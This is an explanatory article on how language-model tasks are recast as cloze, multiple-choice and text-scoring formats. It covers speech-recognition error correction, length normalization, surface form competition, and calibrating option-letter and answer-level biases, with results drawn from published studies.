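# Cloze and multiple-choice versions of generation tasks, and logit calibration in language models

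## Three ways to ask a language model for an answer

A language model predicts how a text continues. It is usually used for open generation, in which a user supplies a question or an instruction and the model writes an answer with no candidates in the prompt. Developers can recast many of these tasks as cloze, where the model fills blanks in a given text, or as multiple choice, where it picks from a short list. Recasting changes which answers the model can reach, how it reaches them and what kind of mistakes it makes. Multiple choice also introduces a bias toward certain option letters or positions, regardless of the text there. Logit calibration corrects for this bias by estimating how strongly the model favors each letter and dividing that estimate out of the model's probabilities.

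### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, depending on the model. All the tokens a model knows make up its vocabulary. Given a text so far (the prompt), the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

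p(token i) = e^(logit i) / (sum of e^(logit j) over all tokens j)

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through this for the prompt "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut to four words. The middle column here adds the intermediate step.

| Next token | Logit | e^logit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | .44 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | .33 |
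| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | .15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | .08 |

To write text, the program picks one token from this distribution (the most probable one, or a random draw), appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

Subtracting from a logit divides its value in the third column. Subtracting 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, from the logit of "all" halves that value from 3.32 to 1.66. The four probabilities become .28, .42, .19 and .10, and "the" now has the highest. Logit calibration applies the same arithmetic to the logits of option letters.

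The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. In the textbook's example, the model gives "all" a probability of .44 and then gives "the" a probability of .77, so "all the" has probability .44 × .77, or about .34. Products of many numbers below one soon become too small to handle, so practitioners add logarithms instead. Here the logarithms are −0.82 and −0.26, and their sum, −1.08, is the log-probability of the text. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. Each further token can only lower the sum, so long candidate answers start at a disadvantage against short ones, and evaluators usually correct for length in some way.

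### One uncertain word, three formats

Speech recognition makes a good example, because the doubt often sits in a single word. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Listen Again and Choose the Right Answer*, use an utterance for which the recognizer produced several competing transcripts. Simplified a little, the transcripts all run "Think he ___ need it", and the gap holds "rarely", "really" or "rally". Suppose the speaker in fact said "Think he really needs it". A developer who wants a language model to settle the matter can put the question in these ways:

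| Format | What the prompt contains | What the program reads off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open generation | The recognizer caught "Think he … need it", with one word unclear. Write out the full sentence. | Whatever sentence the model writes |
| Text scoring | Think he | The log-probability of "rarely need it", then of "really need it", then of "rally need it" |
| Letter scoring | Think he ___ need it. A. rarely B. really C. rally Answer: | The probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" as the next token |

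With open generation, the model may write "Think he really needs it", which also corrects "need", an error nobody pointed out. Or it may write "He really needs it", which is better English but not what the speaker said. Hu and colleagues show an example in which a model deleted "Think" from the start of a sentence because the construction looked ungrammatical, although the recording contained the word.

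In text scoring, the model scores each candidate separately and the program then compares the scores, so the model never sees the list of options. "Rally need it" will score poorly because hardly any English text contains that phrase. "Rarely" and "really" will score much closer to each other, and the text alone isn't enough to choose between them, which is one reason Hu and colleagues also give the model the audio. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) point out in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, that an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense in this format because the prompt doesn't list the other options.

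In letter scoring, the prompt contains all the candidates and the model's whole answer is one token. The program compares only the probabilities of the option letters. Suppose the model gives "B" a probability of .04, "A" .03 and "C" .01. These total .08, so after the program rescales them to add up to one, "B" has the highest probability, at .50. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* has an example where the model earned the point because the correct letter was more probable than the other three, although it would have written "Zygote", the most probable next token overall.

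Some methods mix these approaches. A program can let the model write the letter as ordinary output and then check it. It can also list the candidates without letters and then score each candidate's text, which Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) call the hybrid formulation in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*

The choice of method can change a model's score substantially. Hugging Face, which runs a public ranking of open models, ran three implementations of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The first compared the probabilities of the four letters, the second had the model write a letter, and the third scored the whole answer line, both letter and text. LLaMA-65B got 63.6, 63.7 and 48.8 percent, and Falcon-40B got 55.8, 57.1 and 52.7 percent. Falcon-40B therefore trailed by about eight points under the first implementation and led by about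 four under the third. The prompts also differed slightly, so the method may not explain the entire gap.

Neither format is always better. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models on eight benchmarks with both letter scoring and text scoring. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the models averaged 77.8 percent with letters and 41.5 percent with text. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, they averaged 34.4 percent with letters and 70.8 percent with text. HellaSwag has four options, so the letter score is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, even though the text score shows that the same models could do the task.

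### Two meanings of "cloze"

The earliest version came from psychology. In 1953 Wilson Taylor proposed the "cloze procedure", which measures how readable a passage is by deleting words mechanically, asking readers to restore them from context, and counting how often they succeed. Matuschak, in his notes on Taylor's *"Cloze Procedure"*, traces the word to "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for the tendency to complete a familiar but broken pattern. He also stresses that Taylor meant mechanical deletion, unlike the gaps in an exam, which a teacher chooses to test particular facts. According to *Mask and Cloze* (2022), a paper on generating such tests by computer, deleting random words or every nth word is enough.

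Language teachers later also used multiple-choice questions, which supply the right word along with several wrong ones, called distractors. *Mask and Cloze* repeats the common criticism that test takers answer these questions by elimination and so need less command of the language. The cloze test also became a task for machines. The 2019 survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* defines this task as restoring a word or name removed from a passage, and notes that only some datasets supply a list of candidate answers.

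In work on large language models, "cloze" then came to have two meanings. For Hu and colleagues, a cloze test is a text with blanks and lettered options for each blank. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) uses "cloze prompting" to mean text scoring and contrasts it with "multiple choice prompting", which is letter scoring. Gu and colleagues trace this second meaning to the evaluation of GPT-3 in 2020, where the prompt gave a question and the word "Answer:", and the program put each candidate after it, as if filling a blank at the end. This meaning is now standard in benchmarking. For example, *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday physical reasoning in more than 100 languages, offers a "cloze" format, which divides each candidate's log-probability by its length, and a "generation" format.

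The two uses of "cloze" are nearly opposite, because the prompt lists the candidates in the cloze test of Hu and colleagues but must leave them out in "cloze prompting". A finding in one literature that "cloze" beats multiple choice therefore has to be restated in the other's terms before it can be applied there. Separate names avoid this confusion. A *cloze test* is a text with blanks and listed candidates for each, and *text scoring* is ranking candidates by the probability of their full text.

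### Two meanings of "calibration"

Calibration usually means confidence calibration, the match between a stated probability and how often the answer is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she forecast a 70 percent chance of rain. Likewise, a language model is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the answers it gives with probability .70 are correct.

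Logit calibration is based on the idea that the probability a model gives to the letter "A" reflects both the merit of the text behind "A" and the model's general tendency to answer "A", called the letter prior. The method estimates this prior and divides the probability by it or, equivalently, subtracts the prior's logarithm from the logits. Within a few paragraphs, Robinson and colleagues use "calibration" both in the name of a method for adjusting answer probabilities and for how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

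Confidence calibration and logit calibration change the logits differently. A common remedy for poor confidence calibration is to divide all logits by one number, the temperature, which raises or lowers the model's confidence in the same answer. Jurafsky and Martin show that a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" in the example above from .44 to .59 without changing the order of the four words. Logit calibration subtracts a different amount from each letter's logit, so it can change which answer ranks first. A model may need either correction without the other. For example, a model with no bias toward any letter can still be very overconfident.

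### Why recast a task at all

The simplest reason is the number of possible answers. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) defines open generation as producing any string of tokens of any length, and selection as choosing one of M listed answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 3 × 10^23 different five-token strings, but only three candidates for the gap in the transcript. Hu and colleagues note that competing transcripts of one utterance usually differ in a few tokens, so a model asked for the whole sentence must also reproduce words that were never in doubt. They worry that it then loses track of which words matter.

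Models also behave more steadily when there are fewer possible answers. Rahmani and colleagues had six models revise their own answers for up to five rounds. Free-text answers improved quickly in the first round or two, then often stalled or got worse because later revisions drifted from the question. Answers selected from a list improved slowly and rarely went from right to wrong, but a wrong first choice also tended to stay unchanged.

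Evaluators also need answers that a simple program can check. Free-form answers make this difficult because one idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are what is being tested. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem. An evaluator can pay people to grade, use a model as the grader, or restrict the possible answers so that a program can check them. Multiple choice is the most common way to restrict them. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for 1,500 graduate-level mathematics questions because grading free answers in mathematics relies on text matching, software that tests whether two formulas are equal, or human judgment, and each of these can introduce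 inconsistencies.

Finally, a closed list yields a probability for each candidate. Open generation has no obvious equivalent, because the probability of an answer is spread over all the ways of phrasing it. The candidate probabilities can show progress that accuracy misses. Qian and colleagues note that accuracy scores each question as 0 or 1, so a steady rise in the right answer's probability during training doesn't improve the score until that answer overtakes the others. However, Biderman and colleagues point out that many commercial services do not expose log-probabilities, and an outside evaluator then has to let the model write its answer.

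Recasting a generation task as a choice from a list limits the model to the listed answers, and the list itself influences which one it picks. For example, choosing among "rarely", "really" and "rally" cannot correct "need" to "needs", so Hu and colleagues had to add a separate step of free rewriting to catch such errors. Robinson and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered "A" to a question when "A" was pizza, and "A" again after they reordered the options so that "A" was French beans.

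## Turning a generation task into blanks and options

ClozeGER, a system by Hu and colleagues, corrects speech recognition errors. It is named after generative error correction (GER), an older method in which a language model takes several competing transcripts of an utterance and generates a corrected one. ClozeGER starts with the same transcripts, but a program turns them into a cloze test before passing them to the model.

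### From competing transcripts to a cloze test

The transcripts come from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, which extends many partial transcripts in parallel and drops the least probable as it goes. The dataset that Hu and colleagues use keeps the five most probable distinct transcripts, ranked by probability. This ranked set is called an N-best list.

The next step lines the transcripts up word by word. In the full version of the "rarely, really, rally" example, the transcripts also disagree about the first word. Three transcripts that would lead to the published question are these:

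| Rank | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | think | he | rarely | need | it |
| 2 | think | he | really | need | it |
| 3 | (null) | he | rally | need | it |

The third transcript has no "think", so the program puts a null token there, a placeholder for "no word". Without it, "he" would line up with "think" and every later column would be off by one. Hu and colleagues do not name their alignment algorithm. A common choice is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method, ROVER, which aligns the output of several recognizers by edit distance and then takes a weighted vote. ClozeGER uses a language model instead of a vote.

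Columns in which all the transcripts agree ("he", "need", "it") become the context, and the other columns become blanks. The options for each blank follow the order of the transcripts, so option A comes from the top-ranked one:

- Text: [Blank1] he [Blank2] need it
- [Blank1]: A. Think; B. (null)
- [Blank2]: A. rarely; B. really; C. rally

The prompt contains an instruction, the recording, this text and its options. The instruction explains the blank markers, the letters and the null token, and tells the model to "listen to the speech and write an answer choice for each blank". Hu and colleagues used SpeechGPT, a language model that accepts audio as well as text, and trained it further on questions of this kind. If the model answers A for the first blank and B for the second, the program fills in "Think he really need it".

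"Need" should be "needs", but the word is part of the context, so no option can change it. That leaves one of five words wrong, a word error rate of 20 percent. ClozeGER catches such errors in a rewriting step, which prompts the model again with the filled sentence and the recording to produce a corrected transcript.

Ma and colleagues give a starker example, from a surgical text about removing the stomach "without spilling its contents". The five transcripts differ on an earlier word ("ligatches", "ligatures", "ligages"), so a cloze test built from them would put a blank there. But all five have "spinning" instead of "spilling", so the test would include "spinning" in the context, which a reader assumes is correct. GPT-4, writing freely from the same list, restored "spilling".

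Older speech systems also focused on the uncertain passages. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that divides the recognizer's alternatives into "islands of confusability" and rescores one island at a time while keeping the surrounding words fixed. It skips any island where the recognizer already has fairly high confidence. ClozeGER doesn't check confidence, so it turns any disagreement among the five transcripts into a blank.

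The order of the options matters too. The top-ranked transcript is usually the best one, and a model can learn to use that. Ma and colleagues trained a small model, T5, to write corrections from ranked lists of ten. Its word error rate on clean audiobook recordings rose from 2.90 to 3.31 percent when they shuffled the lists, and to 3.50 percent when they reversed them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had no such training, did about equally well in any order. But if the options stay in ranked order, A is the right answer to most training questions, and the model comes to favor A. *Game-Oriented ASR Error Correction via RAG-Enhanced LLM* (2025) takes its candidates from several recognizers and shuffles them so that the model does not learn to favor one recognizer.

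### The oracle score

The oracle score is the result a system would get if it always chose the best listed candidate. Computing it requires the correct answers, so it can be used to evaluate a list but not to correct errors. For transcripts, the oracle score is a word error rate, and no method that only chooses from the list can go below it.

The lowest possible error rate depends on whether the model chooses between whole transcripts or word by word. Suppose the correct transcript is "Think he really needs it", and the second transcript above had also lost its "think". The best whole transcripts would then each have an error rate of 40 percent, since "Think he rarely need it" gets two words wrong and "he really need it" drops one word and gets another wrong. In a cloze test, the model could take "think" from the first transcript and "really" from the second, so only "need" would be wrong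 and the error rate would be 20 percent.

Hu and colleagues report an N-best oracle for the best whole transcript in the list and a "compositional" oracle for the best sentence that uses words from anywhere in the list. All numbers are word error rates in percent.

| Test set | Recognizer alone | Best whole transcript | Best combination of words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business news (WSJ) | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
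| Accented speech (CommonVoice) | 14.4 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| Telephone calls (SwitchBoard) | 16.4 | 13.3 | 4.6 |
| Interviews in African American English (CORAAL) | 29.2 | 27.9 | 10.9 |

On the interviews, even a perfect choice among whole transcripts would lower the error by little more than one point, so there is little reason to use that format. The list contains most of the words needed for a much better transcript, but they are scattered across different candidates. The exact figures are uncertain because that test set has only 100 utterances. The last column may also make the cloze test look somewhat better than it is, because the definition does not tie a word to the place where the recognizer heard it.

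Combining words also risks producing a sentence the recognizer never proposed. The example above allows 2 × 3 = 6 sentences from three transcripts, and five blanks with five options each would allow 3,125, most of them new. One of Hu and colleagues' sample questions is "[Blank1] one u s [Blank2]", where the right answers are "said" and "diplomat". A model that gets the first blank right but chooses "dollar" for the second produces "said one u s dollar". The two blanks depend on each other, and choosing a whole transcript would have kept their words together.

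Ma and colleagues restrict their T5 model to sentences in the recognizer's lattice, a graph in which every path from start to end is a possible sentence. The lattice holds more sentences than an N-best list but not every combination of words. This method needs the recognizer's internal scores, which commercial services rarely provide, whereas blanks need only the list of transcripts.

A longer list of candidates lowers the oracle error rate, which is the rate if the best candidate were always chosen, but makes that candidate harder to pick. Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, studied a speech recognizer with an error rate of 6.02 percent on difficult audiobook recordings. The oracle rate was 4.44 percent with 16 candidates and 3.53 percent with 128. But the rank correlation between the recognizer's own scores and the actual error rate, where −1 would be perfect, weakened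 from −0.57 with 4 candidates to −0.27 with 128. Novosad tried eleven ways of picking among 16 candidates using only the recognizer's own information, and none gave a statistically significant gain. Adding a separate text model did, though it closed only part of the gap to the oracle rate.

Adding variety to a list of transcripts improves it more efficiently than making it longer. Whisper's transcripts often differ only in punctuation or capitals. Ma and colleagues counted an average of 3.0 distinct transcripts among five for audiobooks, against 4.9 for another recognizer. When they combined two transcripts from Whisper with three from the other recognizer, the oracle error rate was 3.35 percent, compared with 5.24 and 4.59 percent for five from either one alone. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) removes near-copies by keeping only transcripts that remain distinct after a program has standardized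 the text.

### Other sources of candidates

In relation extraction, the options come with the task, whereas in speech correction they come from another system's errors. The task is to identify how two things named in a sentence are related, choosing from a fixed set of labels such as "per:city_of_birth". Zhang, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2023), in *Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors*, write a sentence template for each label and fill in the two names. For a news sentence that mentions "Amanda Knox of Seattle", the options are that Amanda Knox was born in the city Seattle, that she died there, that she lives there, or that she has no known relation to it.

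Templates let the model compare two sentences instead of decoding a label. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) doesn't use them. Its prompt lists only the labels and tells the model to choose exactly one. Template wording can affect results a good deal. Zhang and colleagues tested four sets of templates on the same data, and their best model's F1 ranged from 48.7 to 59.4. F1 combines the share of relations a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

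A fixed label set assumes that the labels cover every case, which the definition of the task usually guarantees. Shortening the set also assumes that the information used to shorten it is correct. Zhang and colleagues remove labels that do not fit the types of the two names. For example, a person has no headquarters. If the data gives the wrong type, the filter may remove the right answer. One of their four datasets has no types, so the model had to choose among all 19 options.

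A smaller model can also shorten the list of options. The 2023 paper *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* covers several tasks in which a program labels parts of a sentence. A small model trained for the task ranks the labels, and its top three plus "None" become the options for a large model. One question is about "The New Yorker" in a sentence about a reporter covering an election for it. The options are a broadcast program, a kind of written art, a media organization, or no known type. The large model can correct the small model's ranking, but it can't recover the right label if the small model ranked it fourth or lower. Such losses seem to have been rare on the three datasets, since GPT-4's scores fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points when it got the whole label set instead of the top three.

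When neither a label set nor a helper model is available, the language model can write the candidates itself. *ProGRes* (2024) does this for speech recognition, because choosing helps little when the right transcript is missing from the list. One language model reads the recognizer's list and adds its own transcript, then a second model scores the extended list. The final ranking combines those scores with the recognizer's confidence. Peyghan and colleagues describe a variant in which a model writes M revisions of each of N transcripts, giving M × N candidates to choose from. This approach depends on the model sometimes writing the right answer and the scores picking it out. If all the model's attempts share a mistake, choosing among them cannot correct it.

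Names are a special case because a speech recognizer may never produce an unfamiliar one. *DeRAGEC* (2025) builds cloze questions whose options are candidate names, each with a phonetic similarity score and a short definition. The model must explain its choice before giving it. The correct name can be an option even if it appears in no transcript, as long as it was included when the candidates were compiled.

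### "None of these", and options that are equally good

ClozeGER's null token means that no word belongs in the gap, and there is no option for cases where the right word is missing from the list. Another of its sample questions is "durable goods [Blank1] frequently are highly volatile from month to month", with the options "and goods", null, "and fluids", "and foods" and "or goods". The answer key gives "and goods", but the speaker, who was reading business news, very probably said "orders". A model trained on such a key learns to pick the top-ranked option when none of them fits.

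In Zhang and colleagues' questions, the "no known relations" template is an ordinary statement that is either true or false of the sentence. They also tried scoring every label separately and answering "none" when no score passed a threshold of 0.5, but many correct relations fell below it. The average F1 was 35.0, against 55.8 with "no known relations" as a listed option. Part of the gap arose because they also showed the model only one label at a time in the threshold version.

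A "none of the above" option sometimes has two meanings. To find out whether a language model had seen their test sentences in training, Ma and colleagues showed it the original, a paraphrase and "None of the provided options", and told it to choose the last if it did not know. A model that chooses it may be rejecting both sentences or admitting that it does not know, and its answer does not show which.

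Adding a "None" option doesn't ensure that a model will use it. The 2023 paper on information extraction reports that large models tend to pick a real label when "None" is right. This causes many errors where "None" is the usual answer. In the paper's event-detection data, "None" outnumbers real labels by 44 to 1 among the cases that are easy for the small model. With the full label set and no worked examples, GPT-4 scored 66.5 when given only the hard cases and 5.4 when given all of them. A program also needs a rule for what to do after a "None" answer, such as keeping the top-ranked candidate or letting the model write an answer.

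The opposite problem is a list with more than one good answer. Another ClozeGER question offers "the prime time", "the fine time", "prime time", "fine time" and "primetime", with "prime time" as the key. A model that picks "primetime" has identified the spoken words correctly, but the word error rate counts two errors, one substitution and one deletion. Another sample appears to list "dollar" twice. Duplicates can change the outcome under letter scoring. If the model gives .30 to each "dollar" and .40 to "diplomat", then "diplomat" wins although "dollar" has .60 in total. Standardizing the text and merging identical options prevents this.

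Still, questions are easier to write with options than without. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, had language models write school English questions. A model writing a multiple-choice question has to make sure that exactly one of its options is right, while a model writing a blank without options has to list every answer that is acceptable in English. The models' lists included wrong words and left out valid synonyms. In a small audit of failed questions, stricter rules cut the wrongly included answers from eight to three but raised the omissions from two to four. An automated evaluator passed 99.1 percent of the final multiple-choice questions and 96.5 percent of the blanks. Other models serving as judges disagreed widely about the blanks, so the pass rates are uncertain, but all of them accepted fewer blanks than multiple-choice questions.

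### How many questions, how many tokens

A cloze test can be much shorter than the list of transcripts it came from. LibriSpeech test sentences in Hu and colleagues' data average about 20 words, so five transcripts come to about 100. If the transcripts differ at only two words, the cloze version has 18 words of context and at most 10 words of options, plus the instruction and markers. The model answers with two letters instead of 20 words. The cloze version gets longer as the transcripts differ more, and if they differ everywhere, no context is left and the options are the full transcripts.

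With a label set, the main concern is the number of times the model must be run. One of Zhang and colleagues' datasets has 42 labels, including "no relation". Text scoring, or a yes/no question per label, needs about 42 runs for each sentence, while letter scoring needs one. *M-BRe* (2025) compares yes/no questions with an intermediate design that splits the labels into groups and asks one question per group. Each prompt then has room for a definition and an example of every label in its group. Because each group may return a different label, the answers have to be reconciled afterward.

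Asking the large model fewer questions saves more than shortening them. In the 2023 extraction paper, the large model handles only the 0.5 to 10 percent of cases in which the small model has low confidence. Together with the shorter prompts, this cut cost and delay by about 80 to 90 percent compared with using the large model for every case.

### Conditions for recasting without loss

Relation extraction with a complete label set can meet all of the following conditions. Speech correction usually fails the first two.

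- **The right answer is on the list.** The oracle score on examples with known answers gives the smallest possible loss.
- **The text around the blanks is correct.** Errors that all the candidates share need a separate step that may rewrite the context.
- **The blanks can be filled independently.** Where one choice constrains another, as with "said" and "diplomat", one blank should cover both, or the options should be whole candidates.
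- **Exactly one option is right** once spelling and punctuation are standardized. Otherwise the grader must accept every right one.
- **"None of these" is available where it can be true**, has one meaning, and leads to a defined next step.
- **The options fit in one prompt**, or the filter that shortens the list rarely drops the right answer.

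## Scoring the answer text or scoring the option letter

Given a list of candidate answers, a program can find the one the model favors by scoring either the text of each answer or its option letter. Text scoring can rank an answer highly just because its wording is common. Letter scoring works only if the model connects each letter to its answer text, which many models do badly.

### Adding up a candidate's tokens

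In text scoring, a candidate's score is its log-probability after the question, added up token by token. With x for the question and y1, y2 and so on for the candidate's tokens:

score(y) = log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + log p(y3 | x, y1, y2) + …

The candidate with the highest score is taken as the model's answer. Raimondi and colleagues like this method for mathematics questions because it requires no reply parsing or random sampling.

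Summing the log-probabilities of a candidate's tokens favors short candidates. A question from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, asks "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options include "Cup" and "Whirlpool bath". Suppose "Cup" is one token with a log-probability of −5.0, while "Whirl", "pool" and "bath" get −7.0, −0.1 and −0.9. The sums are −5.0 and −8.0, so "Cup" scores higher. Evaluators usually correct for this by dividing the sum by the candidate's length in tokens, called length normalization. The averages per token are −5.0 and −2.7, so "Whirlpool bath" scores higher.

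Length normalization led to the right answer here, "Whirlpool bath", because "pool" is nearly certain after "Whirl", but a wrong candidate with an equally predictable ending would gain just as much. Kumar (2022), in *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering*, tested length normalization with the largest GPT-2 model on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. On the 213 questions where the right answer was the shortest option, accuracy was 52 percent with the plain sum and 18 percent with the normalized score, which is worse than guessing. On the 266 questions where the right answer was the longest, accuracy was 25 percent with the plain sum and 55 percent with the normalized score. Over the whole benchmark, normalization lowered accuracy from 37.2 to 33.8 percent.

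Evaluators also measure length in different units, which can change how candidates rank. Some divide by tokens, some by characters, and *Global PIQA* divides by bytes. Gu and colleagues found that dividing by characters slightly improved some models' scores on a benchmark whose only answers are "yes" and "no", because "yes" is one letter longer.

### One meaning, many wordings

Besides length, the wording of the listed answer also affects its score. "Bathtub" and "A bathtub" would also answer the question about water, and a language model is much more likely to produce them than "Whirlpool bath", but neither is on the list. The probabilities of all possible strings sum to one, so any probability the model gives to "Bathtub" is unavailable to the listed answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect after an answer's surface form, which is its exact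 string of characters.

Their clearest case is a question about the most populous nation in North America. Given the options "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 assigns "USA" the higher probability. If "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", it assigns "Canada" the higher probability. This happens because few people write "U.S. of A.", even though Canada is no better an answer than before.

Text scoring is sensitive even to capitalization that wouldn't matter to a reader. Robinson and colleagues randomly switched letters in the options between upper and lower case and tested Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on code. Accuracy fell by 12.4 points on average under text scoring, but by 1.3 points under letter scoring, where the model only has to output "A" or "B".

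### Dividing by the answer's probability without the question

The remedy that Holtzman and colleagues propose is to ask how much more probable the question makes an answer, compared with how probable the answer was anyway. Their example comes from COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. The prompt is "The bar closed because", and the candidates are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gives the crowd the higher probability. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic:

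| Candidate | Probability after "The bar closed because" | Probability after "because" alone | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| it was crowded | .0020 | .0016 | 1.25 |
| it was 3 AM | .0010 | .0001 | 10 |

People give "it was crowded" as a reason for many things, so knowing that the bar closed hardly changes its probability. The same fact makes "it was 3 AM" ten times as probable, so that candidate now scores higher. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of question and answer is the logarithm of this ratio, the answer's probability with the question divided by its probability without it.

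The ratio helps with competing wordings because of Bayes' rule, which allows the same quantity to be written the other way round:

log [ P(y | x) / P(y) ] = log [ P(x | y) / P(x) ]

P(x), the probability of the question, is the same for every candidate, so ranking candidates by the ratio is the same as ranking them by P(x | y), the probability of the question given the answer. Because the question has one fixed wording, "Bathtub" and "Whirlpool bath" don't take probability from each other and can both score well.

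In practice, P(y), the probability of the answer with no context, was erratic, because language models aren't trained to score isolated fragments of text. Holtzman and colleagues replaced it with the probability of the answer after a short phrase typical of the task, such as "because" for COPA or "? the answer is:" for CommonsenseQA. This correction requires scoring every candidate twice.

They compared the methods on 16 sets of questions with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Depending on the size of the model, the ratio was the best method or tied for best on 62.5 to 87 percent of the sets. These are some of the accuracies for the largest GPT-3 model, in percent:

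| Benchmark | Plain sum | Average per token | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The last two rows show that dividing by the probability without the question also removes useful clues. That probability can be low because the wording is rare or because the idea itself is unlikely, and the ratio cancels both effects. On ARC-Easy, many right answers are stock phrases from textbooks, so a candidate that sounds familiar is often correct. HellaSwag's wrong endings came from a language model and are often odd in themselves, which helps to rule them out.

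How much of the gain comes from competing wordings is less certain than the paper suggests. Holtzman and colleagues flipped COPA so that the candidates came first and the model scored the same continuation after each one. This removes the competition, and they concluded that competition was the main reason the plain sum had done worse. But averaged over their eight models, the plain sum scored 71.9 percent on the original questions and about 72.7 on the flipped ones, while the ratio scored 74.8 on the originals. Flipping recovered only about a quarter of the difference between the plain sum and the ratio, and it lowered the score for three of the eight models. It also makes the sentences less natural, which may have reduced accuracy, so the test doesn't establish how much competition contributes.

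Gu and colleagues later compared normalizations on 15 newer models and also found that none was best on every benchmark. The ratio was best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, and dividing by characters was best for all 15 on HellaSwag. Their standard therefore fixes one normalization for each benchmark. The resulting scores were on average within about one point of those from using the best normalization for each model.

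### Answer-level calibration

Kumar starts from a slightly different complaint. If the prompt contains no information about the question, every candidate ought to score the same, and raw probabilities don't meet this requirement. Subtracting the log-probability after a neutral prompt does meet it, and that is the ratio of Holtzman and colleagues again. Kumar's addition is to subtract only part of it:

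score(y) = log P(y | question) − g × log P(y | neutral prompt)

The weight g lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the model's next-token distribution after the question overlaps with the one after the neutral prompt. Both distributions cover the whole vocabulary. If they are identical, g is 1 and all candidates tie. If they don't overlap at all, g is 0 and the plain sum is used unchanged. Kumar tried two standard measures of overlap. One is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. The other, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, multiplies each token's two probabilities, takes the square root and adds up the results.

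In the bar example, "it was 3 AM" wins if g is above .25, and "it was crowded" wins if g is below .25.

The partial correction kept most of the benefit and avoided the worst losses. Its Bhattacharyya version raised the largest GPT-2 model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 37.2 to 49.7 percent, compared with 47.9 percent for the full subtraction. On PIQA, a two-option benchmark of practical know-how, the full subtraction cut accuracy from 70.7 to 60.0 percent, while the partial correction left it at 70.8. The partial correction also treated short and long answers more evenly. On CommonsenseQA, the model chose the right answer 39 percent of the time when it was the shortest option and 50 percent when it was the longest.

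Kumar also explains why the full subtraction lowers accuracy on PIQA. In 1,195 of its 1,838 questions, GPT-2 assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one without seeing the question, so a program could score 65 percent by always choosing the answer that is more probable without the question. Some of the accuracy lost to calibration on such a benchmark was therefore not evidence of understanding, and a higher score doesn't always mean a better scoring method.

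None of these corrections lets the model compare the candidates, so an option like "all of the above" remains a problem, as Holtzman and colleagues concede.

### Binding a letter to its text

Letter scoring avoids most of this, because an option's length and wording don't directly enter the score. But the program must read the right token. Most tokenizers distinguish an "A" at the start of a line from an "A" after a space, so Gu and colleagues put a space before each label in the list to make the label and the answer the same token.

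When the option letter is scored, the model must work out which text is the right answer and then output the letter attached to it. Robinson and colleagues call this symbol binding and measure it by asking a question with its options in every possible order, which means 24 orders for four options. The score is the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent answer text. A model that always answers "A" scores 25 percent, since each text is at A in a quarter of the orders. The measure ignores correctness, so a model that always picks the same wrong text scores 100 percent.

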